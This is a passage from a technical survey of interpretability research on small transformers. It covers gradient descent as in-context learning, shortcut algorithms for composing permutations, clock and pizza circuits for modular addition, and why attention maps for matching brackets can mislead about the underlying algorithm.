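Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that for one linear attention layer, a gradient step is the best possible solution. They assume normally distributed inputs, a normally distributed weight vector and outputs without noise. The weights with the lowest expected loss then perform one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which uses a different step size in each direction. With $n$ examples, the step size in a direction where the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ is

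$$\left( \frac{n+1}{n}\,\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n} \sum_k \lambda_k \right)^{-1} .$$

If all variances are 1, the step size for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions is $n/(n+d+1)$. With ten examples in ten dimensions it is 10/21, or about 0.48, and it approaches 1 as the number of examples grows. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) has a similar result for a different distribution of the data.

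The theorem helps explain why the one-layer experiment matched so well. Such a layer cannot compute an exact solution, and the best it can do is a gradient step. The match therefore shows that training found the optimum, but not that training tends to produce gradient descent rather than some other good algorithm.

Training also doesn't necessarily end at a minimum of the loss. Ahn and colleagues report that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that gradient descent converges to the same solution for one layer. Nichani and colleagues' proof for Markov chains also follows the training process. For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues prove less. They fix many weights at zero and show that, among the remaining settings, some that perform preconditioned gradient descent have a loss gradient arbitrarily close to zero. With slightly fewer weights fixed, the same holds for a method that includes GD++.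 Training could stop at such a point, but there may be others, and the theorem doesn't establish which one training reaches.

They therefore also trained three-layer networks of the restricted form on five-dimensional inputs with unequal variances. Averaged over five runs, the learned matrices approached multiples of the inverse covariance matrix, as the theory predicts. They did not approach multiples of the identity matrix, so the networks had not learned plain gradient descent. This comparison uses the weights of all three layers, but the researchers had set the zero entries in advance.

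Two papers from 2026 extend the proofs to other targets. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates the training data with a known network, the teacher, and studies whether a transformer recovers the teacher's parameters. Each output of the teacher averages the inputs at $K$ fixed positions and applies a linear map, possibly followed by a simple nonlinear function. Some image-processing and graph networks have this form. The paper proves that a one-layer softmax transformer learns both the positions and the map, and that its excess loss after $T$ training steps shrinks in proportion to $1/T$.

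The main simplification is that attention depends only on the tokens' positions, not their content. The attention map is then the same for every input, so the theorem does not cover heads that search for a matching token. The proof also assumes normally distributed inputs and, in effect, unlimited data. When the researchers trained a version in which attention could also use content, the additional weights barely changed, which supports the simplification.

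In *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (Cai and Cao, 2026), a linear attention layer writes down a series of estimates of the hidden weight vector, each based on the prompt and its earlier estimates. Training first uses the successive results of gradient descent as targets, and then the true weight vector. After the second stage, the estimates follow a faster algorithm, the heavy-ball method, which adds part of the previous change to each step:

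$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t \nabla L(w_t) + \beta_t (w_t - w_{t-1}) .$$

None of the training targets came from the heavy-ball method. Cai and Cao let the number of examples grow only in proportion to the dimension so that the method's advantage would be measurable. With many more examples, the data vary almost equally in all directions, and the method has no advantage.

The theorem concerns outputs, not weights. In the second half of the series, each estimate matches the heavy-ball estimate from one step earlier to within a relative error of $\epsilon$. The proof requires a special starting point with nearly all weights at zero, and it keeps one block of weights at zero throughout. It also requires a dimension of at least the order of $e^{(\log 1/\epsilon)^4}$, which is about $e^{450}$ for an error of 1 percent, before constant factors. An error of 50 percent is enough to prove the faster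 convergence, and the condition on dimension is mild at that level.

### Do language models learn this way?

Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that in-context learning in language models relies on similar mechanisms, although they expected their results to explain only a limited part of it. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the experiments do not support extending the result to language models. The regression networks are trained and tested on the same task, in a fixed format of pairs, whereas language models learn to predict ordinary text and acquire in-context learning as a side effect. The existence of weights that can perform gradient descent is weak evidence that training on ordinary text produces them.

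Some of their arguments about weights are less convincing. They calculate that the constructed query and key matrices would be more than 99.99 percent zeros at the size of LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, and find far fewer near-zero weights in the real model. But rotating the residual stream removes nearly all the zeros from such a matrix without changing what the network computes. They also point out that the factor $\eta/N$ in the construction is correct for only one number of examples. Softmax attention largely removes this problem, because it averages over the tokens and so divides by their number.

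Shen and colleagues' behavioural evidence is stronger. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result whatever order the examples are in. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news articles in ten different orders, and its predictions varied much more than those of a copy fine-tuned on the same examples. They even varied more than under two training methods for which order does matter. This rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, but not every related algorithm. Order would also matter in a version of the construction with several layers and a causal mask, because each example's remainder would depend only on the examples before it.

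Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on four text classification datasets, using one to eight examples. The two methods differed in accuracy and in which ten tokens the model ranked as most likely. Fine-tuning gave 42 percent accuracy with eight news articles and 69 percent with 512, which is comparable to in-context learning with far fewer examples. However, von Oswald and colleagues' hypothesis concerns a small model represented inside the network, not the network's own weights. Shen and colleagues tried to test this by fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single layer, and again found a gap. They acknowledged that they could not search everywhere such an internal model might be, and that a claim about every language model and every task may be too strong a target. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

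The question was still open in 2026. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists gradient descent as one theoretical account of in-context learning and averaging over the hypotheses that fit the prompt as another. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, extend the gradient descent approach to prompts that contain earlier answers with scores. They construct attention weights that favour highly scored answers as a reinforcement learning algorithm would. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions, so they measure how strong it is in pretrained models.

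## Two possible algorithms for one task: composing permutations and modular addition

As with induction, more than one algorithm can fit a trained network, so a match with one construction is weak evidence until researchers have tested the alternatives. Researchers have studied competing algorithms in detail for composing a sequence of permutations and for adding two numbers modulo a fixed number.

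### Simulating a long process in few layers

An automaton reads one symbol at a time and moves between a finite number of states. Its new state is $q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$, where $\sigma_t$ is the current symbol. A transformer could imitate it with one layer per step, but *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that about $\log T$ layers are enough for $T$ steps. In this construction, each symbol stands for a function from old states to new ones. The network composes neighbouring functions in pairs, then composes the results in pairs, and so on, rather than computing each state from the previous one. The grouping doesn't affect the result because composition is associative.

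With three objects, for example, 231 is the permutation that moves the object in position 1 to position 2, the one in position 2 to position 3, and the one in position 3 to position 1. Applying 213, 132, 231 and 321 in turn to ABC gives BAC, BCA, ABC and CBA. In the tree, the first two permutations combine into 312 and the last two into 213. Then 312 followed by 213 gives 321, which also turns ABC into CBA.

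The network has to output the running result at every position. In layer 1 each position combines its own permutation with the one stored one place back, and in layer 2 with the product stored two places back:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 213 | 132 | 231 | 321 |
| After layer 1 | 213 | 312 | 213 | 213 |
| After layer 2 | 213 | 312 | 123 | 321 |

Seven layers cover 128 permutations. The k-hop construction doubles its reach in the same way, but the positions it attends to depend on the input. In the permutation construction, the distances are always 1, 2, 4 and so on, so the predicted attention maps are the same for every sequence.

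Many automata have an even shallower construction. Liu and colleagues call an automaton solvable if it breaks down into modular counters and memory units, and they proved that a constant number of layers is enough for any solvable automaton. Permutations of three or four objects are solvable. For three objects, the network can track one count modulo 2 and another modulo 3. Permutations of five objects are not solvable, and a constant-depth solution for them would contradict a widely held conjecture about circuits.

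### What accuracy left open

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-type networks with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using fresh sequences of 100 symbols and 20 runs per depth. On every automaton, the best run reached over 99 percent accuracy, but many runs did much worse.

| Task | Solvable | Layers needed for 99%, best run | Layers needed for 99%, median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations of 3 objects | yes | 5 | 7 |
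| Even permutations of 4 objects | yes | 10 | 15 |
| All permutations of 4 objects | yes | 13 | more than 16 |
| Even permutations of 5 objects | no | 7 | 8 |
| All permutations of 5 objects | no | 13 | 16 |

These depths do not identify the algorithm. The solvable tasks did not consistently need fewer layers, although the constant in the constant-depth construction may be large. The tasks also differed in their input symbols, and Liu and colleagues note that larger groups give the network more informative labels. For three objects, the depths do rule out combining two pieces per layer, which would cover only 32 symbols in five layers. The five-layer networks must have combined more pieces at once or used a different shortcut.

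Liu and colleagues did not claim that their networks implement the constructions. They inspected attention maps only for a simpler automaton, which walks along a line of cells with a wall at each end. Their construction for this automaton adds up all the moves and then finds the latest visit to a wall, because moves before that visit don't affect the current position. In a trained four-layer network, a head in the first layer attended evenly to all earlier positions, and heads in the last layer picked out visits to the walls.

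In later experiments with small transformers, *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) found that accuracy on such products collapses beyond a certain length, which grows with depth. This is consistent with pairwise combination, but other algorithms could also handle longer products as depth grows. According to *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), it is still an open question when training favours algebraic shortcuts over sequential or parallel composition.

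### Two algorithms for permutations

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) tested the mechanism directly. They generated a million sequences, each of 100 permutations of either three or five objects, and trained networks to output the running product at every position. Most of their analysis concerns Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text.

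Their associative algorithm is the pairwise scheme in the table of four permutations. The parity-associative algorithm first uses parity to narrow down the answer. Any permutation can be made by repeatedly swapping two objects, and it is even or odd depending on whether the number of swaps is even or odd. In the example, 213, 132 and 321 each take one swap and are odd, while 231 takes two and is even. A product is odd exactly when it contains an odd number of odd permutations. The example has three, so the answer must be 213, 132 or 321. A network can count the odd permutations in a few layers and then use pairwise combination to choose among the remaining candidates.

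The two algorithms lead to different expectations in several tests:

| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | tree that reaches further back in each layer | early heads that attend to odd permutations |
| Probe for the running product | correct for about twice as many positions in each layer | the same |
| Probe for parity | succeeds no earlier than the probe for the product, or never | succeeds at all positions from an early layer on |
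| Patching, same parity | the prefix to restore doubles in each layer | the same |
| Patching, opposite parity | the same doubling | after the early layers, only the full prefix restores the right parity |
| Errors on longer sequences | parity and product fail at the same length | parity stays correct for longer |

The researchers use activation patching, the same kind of causal test that Sesodia and colleagues used on cycles. They take two sequences that differ only in the first permutation, restore the original activations of the first few positions at one layer, and measure how far the output returns to the original answer. In the example, after layer 1 of the associative algorithm, restoring position 1 has no effect on position 4, because position 2 already contains what position 4 will read. Restoring both positions 1 and 2 brings back the original answer.

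In a parity-associative network, position 4 would by then also hold the parity of the altered sequence. If the two parities differ, restoring positions 1 and 2 corrects the rest of the answer but leaves the parity wrong.

The trained networks fell into two groups that fit these patterns, and probing and patching always placed each network in the same group. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step tracking, which would make the probe's reach grow by a fixed amount per layer. They also did not find a fully parallel solution, although one exists for three objects.

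Attention maps helped distinguish the two algorithms because each should produce a different attention pattern. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. The top heads in parity-associative networks scored 90 percent for three objects and 84 percent for five, compared with 3 and 6 percent in associative networks. The evidence for the tree is weaker. Li and colleagues plotted only connections with an attention weight above 0.95 that also ranked among the strongest, and even so the plots contained redundant and crossing branches.

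It is also unclear how the second stage of the parity-associative algorithm works. In the networks for three objects, the six possible products formed a triangular prism in the space of activations, with parity along its length and a pair of permutations at each corner. The pairs differed between networks. In one possible arrangement, the pairs are 123 and 213, 132 and 312, and 231 and 321. The pairs of two pieces then do not determine the pair of their product. For example, 312 followed by 123 is 312, but 312 followed by 213 is 321. The network must therefore use the parity of each piece again when it combines them. Li and colleagues describe this stage as brittle and suspect that it relies partly on memorisation. Associative networks generally remained accurate on longer sequences.

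They also caution that the signatures are "necessary, but not sufficient", so a third algorithm could pass the same tests.

### What tipped the choice

Changing only the order of the training data sometimes changed which algorithm a network learned. Architecture and initialisation had the clearest effect on how many networks learned each algorithm, and model size had little effect. GPT-2 networks split roughly evenly, whether or not they were pretrained on text. Pythia networks tended to learn the associative algorithm when pretrained on text and the parity-associative one when randomly initialised. Li and colleagues classified the networks by their errors at different lengths after 10,000 training steps, which is less direct evidence than patching.

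They could also steer the outcome:

| Training before the permutation task | Algorithm learned afterwards |
|---|---|
| Predicting parity | parity-associative |
| Predicting the next symbol in sequences with uneven, topic-like symbol frequencies | associative in every case |
| Predicting the next symbol in random sequences | no change in the proportions |

A curriculum of increasing length had no clear effect. Two of five GPT-2 networks learned the associative algorithm, and three learned the other. The two groups differed early in training. The associative networks learned parity and product together, while the others learned parity for the full length before learning the product.

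### Clock and pizza

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ and must output the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by $p$. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers with $p = 59$. In the networks they analysed, the embedding of each number lies on a circle, $E_a = (\cos wa, \sin wa)$, with $w = 2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$. A network usually has several such circles, each with a different $k$.

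The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier in a similar network, adds the two angles:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb .$$

A similar identity gives $\sin w(a+b)$. The score for a candidate answer $c$ is $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest at the correct answer. The method must multiply a number that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input.

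The pizza algorithm averages the two embeddings instead:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2} \left( \cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2} \right).$$

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 + 3 and 10 + 6 both give 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards the 2, and that of 10 and 6 lies towards the 8, directly opposite. The feed-forward network has to assign both ends of the line to the same answer. It can do this with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is approximately $\cos 2t$. The score for $c$ is then about

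$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c) .$$

The extra factor makes the network less certain when $a$ and $b$ lie far apart on the circle. On a clock face, the pairs 5 and 11 and 0 and 6 both have their midpoint at the centre, even though their sums modulo 12 are different (4 and 6).

Averaging needs no selective attention. Zhong and colleagues obtained their example pizza network by fixing every attention weight at the same constant. The attention map is then identical for all inputs, and the feed-forward network does the computation that distinguishes one sum from another. Near-uniform attention can also be enough for balanced brackets.

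Two measures distinguish the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity compares how the score for an answer responds to small changes in $E_a$ and in $E_b$. The two responses are equal in a pizza network, which uses only the sum of the embeddings, but generally not in a clock. Distance irrelevance is the spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference $a - b$, divided by the spread over all pairs. It is low if the score depends mainly on the difference, as the pizza formula predicts.

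| | Clock example | Pizza example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | learned | constant |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 100% | 91.4% |

Zhong and colleagues also isolated each circle in the pizza example and compared its output with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance. The clock formula, though wrong here, still explained about 75 percent, so a wrong formula can seem to fit quite well when the right one isn't available for comparison.

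To see what determines which algorithm a network learns, they mixed learned attention with constant attention in varying proportions. Networks learned the pizza algorithm when attention was mostly constant and the clock algorithm when it was mostly learned, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed a higher share of learned attention to learn the clock, perhaps because extra width helps the feed-forward layers more than attention.

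### One algorithm or two?

Two papers in 2025 argued that the clock and the pizza are versions of the same algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) make the milder argument in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so the number is 10. In the trained networks, a neuron with a given frequency responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Combining several frequencies narrows the candidates to the answer.

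In clocks, pizzas and networks without attention, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. But McCracken and colleagues accept that "very different" circuits can compute these features, so their argument allows for a real difference at a lower level.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that difference. They model the input to a neuron in the feed-forward layer as

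$$\cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R) .$$

This adds a term for $a$ to a term for $b$ and never multiplies them, so a clock cannot arise. If every neuron has $\phi_L = \phi_R$, the neurons together contain only the sum of the two embeddings, as in the pizza. If the two phases are independent, the neurons keep both embeddings separately. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analysed the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and found that two dimensions captured over 99 percent of the variation in a group of neurons in both the clock and the pizza. They also trained 703 networks of each architecture. With both learned and constant attention, most neurons responded most strongly when $a$ was close to $b$, as expected if the phases are equal.

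Their appendix contains evidence that the two kinds of network differ. Gradient symmetricity still separated them strongly on average, although some individual networks overlapped. The gap was 0.78 on a statistical measure of distance between distributions, compared with 0.21 for distance irrelevance, which does not fit their statement that the two kinds are very close under all metrics. Some neurons in the networks with learned attention also contained a term that depends directly on $a + b$, which is the product the clock needs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the learned attention as a weak non-linearity.

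*Assign and Add* (2026) found evidence for addition in a different network, a two-layer transformer that learned modular arithmetic with and without variables. The paper computed the second layer's attention output for each number separately, added the two outputs and passed the sum through the feed-forward network. This gave the right answer for 99.94 percent of pairs, so that network did not need attention to multiply the numbers.

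Recent papers still use the clock account. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes the standard network as a clock, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites clock and pizza as two solutions while noting the unified account. Researchers have a similar dispute about networks that multiply group elements such as permutations. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) cites this dispute as a reminder that experts disagree about what a model has learned.

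Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues study the inputs to the neurons, while Zhong and colleagues study gradients and output scores. The reanalysis makes a pure clock unlikely in these networks, but it doesn't account for the differences in gradients.

### Inputs on which the rivals disagree

The most useful inputs are those for which the two algorithms predict different attention maps or different errors, and random inputs can include many that do not distinguish them. If the first of several permutations of three objects is replaced at random with a different one, two of the five possible replacements have the same parity as the original. For those two, patching gives the same result under both algorithms. Only the other three distinguish the algorithms, so an experimenter should analyse the two cases separately, as Li and colleagues did.

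Wrong answers on long sequences provide another test, which doesn't require access to the network's activations. At lengths where a parity-associative network still tracks parity but not the full product, nearly all its errors should have the right parity. If errors were spread evenly over the five wrong products, three fifths of them would have the wrong parity.

For modular addition, the pairs to choose are those nearly opposite each other on a circle. In the pizza example, the numbers 0 and 26 are almost exactly opposite on the circle with $k = 17$. The factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, which is absent from the clock formula, is 0.03 for this pair. The contrast is harder to see in the full network because its other two main circles, with $k = 3$ and $k = 44$, have factors of 0.53 and 0.34 for the same pair. Zhong and colleagues therefore removed all circles but one. The pizza network's accuracy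 then fell to zero at particular differences between $a$ and $b$, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

Such tests require a formula for each candidate algorithm. Only 34 percent of Zhong and colleagues' successful one-layer networks had circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. The algorithms these networks use are unknown, so nobody can calculate which inputs would test for them.

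## Balanced brackets: many attention maps for one behaviour

Matching brackets has a standard algorithm, and in 2020 researchers found attention maps that seemed to follow it. But in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), Wen, Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can match brackets perfectly with many different attention maps, including one that ignores the content of the input. They call a method "myopic" if it examines one component at a time, such as a single attention map or weight matrix.

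### Bounded Dyck languages

A Dyck language consists of all correctly nested strings of brackets, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". The depth at position $i$ is the number of opening brackets up to that point minus the number of closing ones. A bounded Dyck language has $k$ types of bracket and a maximum depth $D$.

A parser usually checks such a string with a stack, a list that changes only at the top. It puts each opening bracket on the stack. When a closing bracket arrives, it removes the top bracket and checks that the two have the same type. In a bounded language, the stack never holds more than $D$ brackets. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, consider bounded languages closer to human language, in which sentences rarely nest more than three levels deep.

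Most of the networks described here predict the next bracket. Any opening bracket can come next if the depth is below $D$, but a closing bracket must match the last unmatched opening bracket. The network therefore has to determine the type of that opening bracket, which is at the top of the stack.

### A head that follows the stack

*How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) trained two-layer networks with four heads per layer on strings of up to 50 brackets. When each string began with a start symbol, a head in the second layer put almost all its attention weight on the last unmatched opening bracket, or on the start symbol if no bracket was open.

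They also measured how often a network's attention was compatible with a stack. They counted it as compatible if, for the closing brackets in a string, at least one head put its highest weight on the correct opening bracket, leaving out closing brackets after which nothing remained open. With the start symbol, compatibility was perfect at the training lengths and stayed high on longer strings. Without it, networks trained on two bracket types had almost no compatibility on strings of 40 to 50 brackets, yet their accuracy was close to perfect.

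The two kinds of network differed more on longer strings. On strings of 76 to 100 brackets of two types, networks with the start symbol got 93 percent entirely right, while those without it got 15 percent. The stack-like map was therefore associated with better length generalization, but networks did not need it at the lengths they had trained on.

Yao and colleagues built this behaviour into a two-layer construction. In layer 1, each position takes an even average over itself and all earlier positions, with opening brackets counted as 1 and closing brackets as −1. The average at position $i$ is $d_i/i$, where $d_i$ is the depth. The feed-forward network and layer normalisation turn this average into a point $\mathbf{d}_i = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ with $\theta = \arctan\frac{d_i}{D+2-d_i}$, which is different for every depth.

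In layer 2, position $i$ looks for the most recent opening bracket at its own depth, which is always the last unmatched one. The score of position $j$ in a string of length $n$ is

$$20D^2\, \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j + 2 o_j + \frac{j}{n},$$

where $o_j$ is 1 for opening brackets and 0 for closing ones. In the string "[[]([]", the last unmatched bracket is the "(" at position 4, so the next closing bracket must be ")".

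| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | [ | [ | ] | ( | [ | ] |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Attention from position 6 in layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With $D = 4$, position 4 scores $322 + 4/6$ and position 2 scores $322 + 2/6$. Position 2 also holds an opening bracket at depth 2, but that bracket is already matched. The two scores differ only in the term $j/n$, so the second layer needs information about the order of the brackets.

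Yao and colleagues also give a construction with $D + 1$ layers and no causal mask. In each layer, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on either side, and pairs of the same type cancel, which removes the nesting from the inside out. The attention maps look nothing like those of the two-layer network.

Yao and colleagues trained networks on strings with eight bracket types, nested up to 10 deep and up to 700 brackets long. Networks with at least two layers were almost perfect on strings of these lengths. On strings of 701 to 1,400 brackets, only networks that encoded position as a single number proportional to it stayed almost perfect. The construction uses the same kind of encoding, but accuracy alone does not show that the networks used its attention pattern. As evidence for that, Yao and colleagues cited the attention maps of Ebrahimi and colleagues.

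### The balance condition

Wen and colleagues determined which attention patterns the second layer can have, assuming a minimal first layer whose output at each position depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there. The second layer has one attention head. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from the head's output and rescales the result to length 1. The layer then adds the position's own vector and applies a feed-forward network.

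Let $s(b, q)$ be the attention score that the current bracket $q$ gives to an earlier bracket $b$, and $v(b)$ the value vector of $b$ after subtracting the mean. The rescaling removes the softmax denominator, so $b$ contributes $e^{s(b,q)}\, v(b)$. A matched pair makes no difference to which brackets can come next. The balance condition therefore requires the contributions of an opening bracket $o$ and its partner $c$ to cancel:

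$$e^{s(o,q)}\, v(o) + e^{s(c,q)}\, v(c) = 0 .$$

This must hold for every closing bracket $q$ after which at least one bracket is still open. The two value vectors must point in opposite directions, and the ratio of their lengths must make up for the difference in attention. Since the values do not depend on $q$, this difference cannot depend on $q$ either:

$$s(o, q_1) - s(c, q_1) = s(o, q_2) - s(c, q_2) .$$

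Wen and colleagues state the condition in this second form. In an attention map, it means the weights of $o$ and $c$ have the same ratio in every row that belongs to such a closing bracket. If an opening bracket gets twice the weight of its partner in one of these rows, it must get twice the weight in all of them, and its partner's value vector must be twice as long as its own. Within this constraint, the head can still give more weight to deep pairs in one row and shallow pairs in another, or to pairs of a particular type.

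To see why the condition is necessary, suppose each matched pair leaves a small remainder. An unmatched "(" contributes the vector (1, 0), an unmatched "[" contributes (0, 1), and every pair adds (0.1, 0.1). With no pairs, the two vectors are 1.41 apart. After 100 pairs, they are (11, 10) and (10, 11). Rescaling turns these into (0.74, 0.67) and (0.67, 0.74), which are only 0.10 apart. As the number of pairs grows, the distance shrinks toward zero, and the feed-forward network can no longer distinguish the two cases. A network that is optimal at every length therefore cannot leave any remainder. The proof also assumes that every value vector is still nonzero after subtracting the mean.

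The condition is also sufficient if the vectors from the first layer are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). For any attention scores that satisfy it, Wen and colleagues choose values that make all matched pairs cancel, with a separate direction for each combination of type and depth. The head's output then contains only the unmatched brackets, which make up the entire stack, and a feed-forward network picks out the top bracket.

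This divides the work differently from Yao and colleagues' network, where attention picks out the top bracket. It also needs a larger feed-forward network, with six layers instead of the usual two and a width proportional to $k^2D^2$.

### Matching brackets with uniform attention

If all attention scores are zero, so are the differences between them, so uniform attention satisfies the balance condition. Wen and colleagues used this to construct a two-layer network in which both layers attend evenly to all positions up to the current one. The network needs a causal mask and a start symbol, but no positional encoding.

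On "[[]([]", layer 1 computes the depth much as in Yao and colleagues' construction. The final position averages over the start symbol, four opening brackets and two closing ones. The brackets contribute $(4-2)/7 = 2/7$ and the start symbol contributes $1/7$. Dividing the first by the second gives the depth, 2. Without the start symbol, "(" and "((" would produce the same averages, so the network could not distinguish them.

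In layer 2, an opening bracket has a positive value in the direction for its type and depth, and its matching closing bracket has the corresponding negative value.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | [ | [ | ] | ( | [ | ] |
| Attention from position 6 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| Value: "[" at depth 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
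| Value: "[" at depth 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value: "(" at depth 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value: "[" at depth 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The average is 1/7 for "[" at depth 1, 1/7 for "(" at depth 2, and zero in the other directions. Layer normalisation raises both numbers to 0.71. The final position's vector encodes the current depth, 2, so the feed-forward network looks up the bracket open at that depth, "(", and predicts ")" as the possible closing bracket. Adding another matched pair would change 1/7 to 1/9, but the normalised values would still be 0.71.

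Wen and colleagues also trained networks with attention fixed to be uniform, and these networks reached over 99 percent accuracy. As in the pizza network with constant attention, the attention map contains no information about how the network solves the task.

The construction handles strings of any length only in exact arithmetic. The average is inversely proportional to the length of the string, so rounding errors limit how long a string it can handle. Handling any length also depends on where the layer normalises. The standard GPT layer that Wen and colleagues use for comparison normalises after adding the position's own vector, which does not shrink. On long strings, the contribution of the unmatched brackets would become negligible beside that vector. For this architecture, a similar balance condition is still necessary but not sufficient for unlimited lengths.

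### Networks that are nearly optimal

Trained networks see strings of limited length and never reach the optimum exactly. For this case, Wen and colleagues proved an approximate version of the condition. Let $S$ be the remainder that one matched pair leaves, the left-hand side of the cancellation equation above. Let $P$ be the length of the head's summed output, before normalisation, on a certain short string of opening brackets followed by one matched pair. If a network is close enough to optimal on strings of length $N$, then

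$$\lVert S \rVert \le \frac{C}{N}\, P ,$$

where $C$ does not depend on $N$. A string of length $N$ can contain up to $N/2$ matched pairs, and if the remainder of each did not shrink as $N$ grows, together they would swamp the unmatched brackets. The theorem also assumes a limit on how quickly the feed-forward network's output can change with its input.

To be "close enough", the error must be below $\left(\frac{q(1-q)}{k^2}\right)^N \epsilon$, where $q$ is the probability of an opening bracket and $\epsilon$ is a small number. The factor multiplying $\epsilon$ is a lower bound on the probability of any one string, so this guarantees a small error even on the rarest string. With two bracket types and $q = 0.5$, the factor is $16^{-N}$. The theorem also requires $N > 8D$, which means at least 33 brackets for a depth of 4, and $16^{-33}$ is about $2 \times 10^{-40}$. No ordinary training run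 comes near this, and the training strings in the experiments had fewer than 28 brackets. The theorem therefore suggests a quantity to measure in trained networks but doesn't guarantee that it will be small.

### A single weight matrix

A further theorem concerns weights instead of attention maps and applies to any task. It relies on pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Wen and colleagues proved that for any target transformer with $L$ layers, with high probability, a wider transformer with $4L$ layers and random weights can be pruned to approximate the target as closely as required. In the proof, two layers of the pruned network imitate each layer of the target, and the remaining $2L$ layers pass on their input unchanged.

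These pass-through layers can be anywhere in the network. So for any weight matrix in the random network, one can make its layer a pass-through layer and prune the other layers to imitate either of two different targets. The two pruned networks compute different functions but share that matrix exactly, so someone who examined only that matrix could not tell them apart.

This is weaker evidence about trained networks than the results on attention. It concerns pruned random networks, and Wen and colleagues modified the architecture to let some layers bypass normalisation. It also covers only one matrix at a time, so it doesn't show how much someone could learn from several matrices together.

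### Forty seeds, many maps

To test whether training favours the stack-like map, Wen and colleagues trained networks with two layers, one head per layer and vectors of length 50. The strings had two bracket types, a maximum depth of 4 and fewer than 28 brackets. Every network predicted at least 97 percent of closing brackets correctly. Their second-layer maps differed between seeds and usually did not single out the last unmatched bracket. Adding a positional encoding also changed the maps.

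The researchers measured the variation between two maps by summing the squared differences between their cells, $\lVert A_1 - A_2 \rVert_F^2$. They averaged this over networks from 40 seeds on the string "]](((()))". They then repeated the experiment with networks trained on prefixes, strings that can end while brackets are still open.

| First layer | Positional encoding | Variation, complete strings | Variation, prefixes |
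|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | proportional to position | 2.20 | 11.92 |
| Trained | none | 2.27 | 14.51 |
| Fixed | none | 0.24 | 0.34 |

For comparison with the first column of results, random maps have an average variation of 2.85. Wen and colleagues conclude from 2.20 and 2.27 that different seeds tend to produce very different maps. These numbers rule out that all 40 networks learned the same map, but the comparison with random maps is less informative, because random maps spread their weight over many positions and so differ little even when they are unrelated. Two heads that each put all their weight on one position per row differ by 2 if they disagree in just one row, so the variation can greatly exceed the random value. In the prefix experiment, some networks attended more to the current position and others more to the start of the string.

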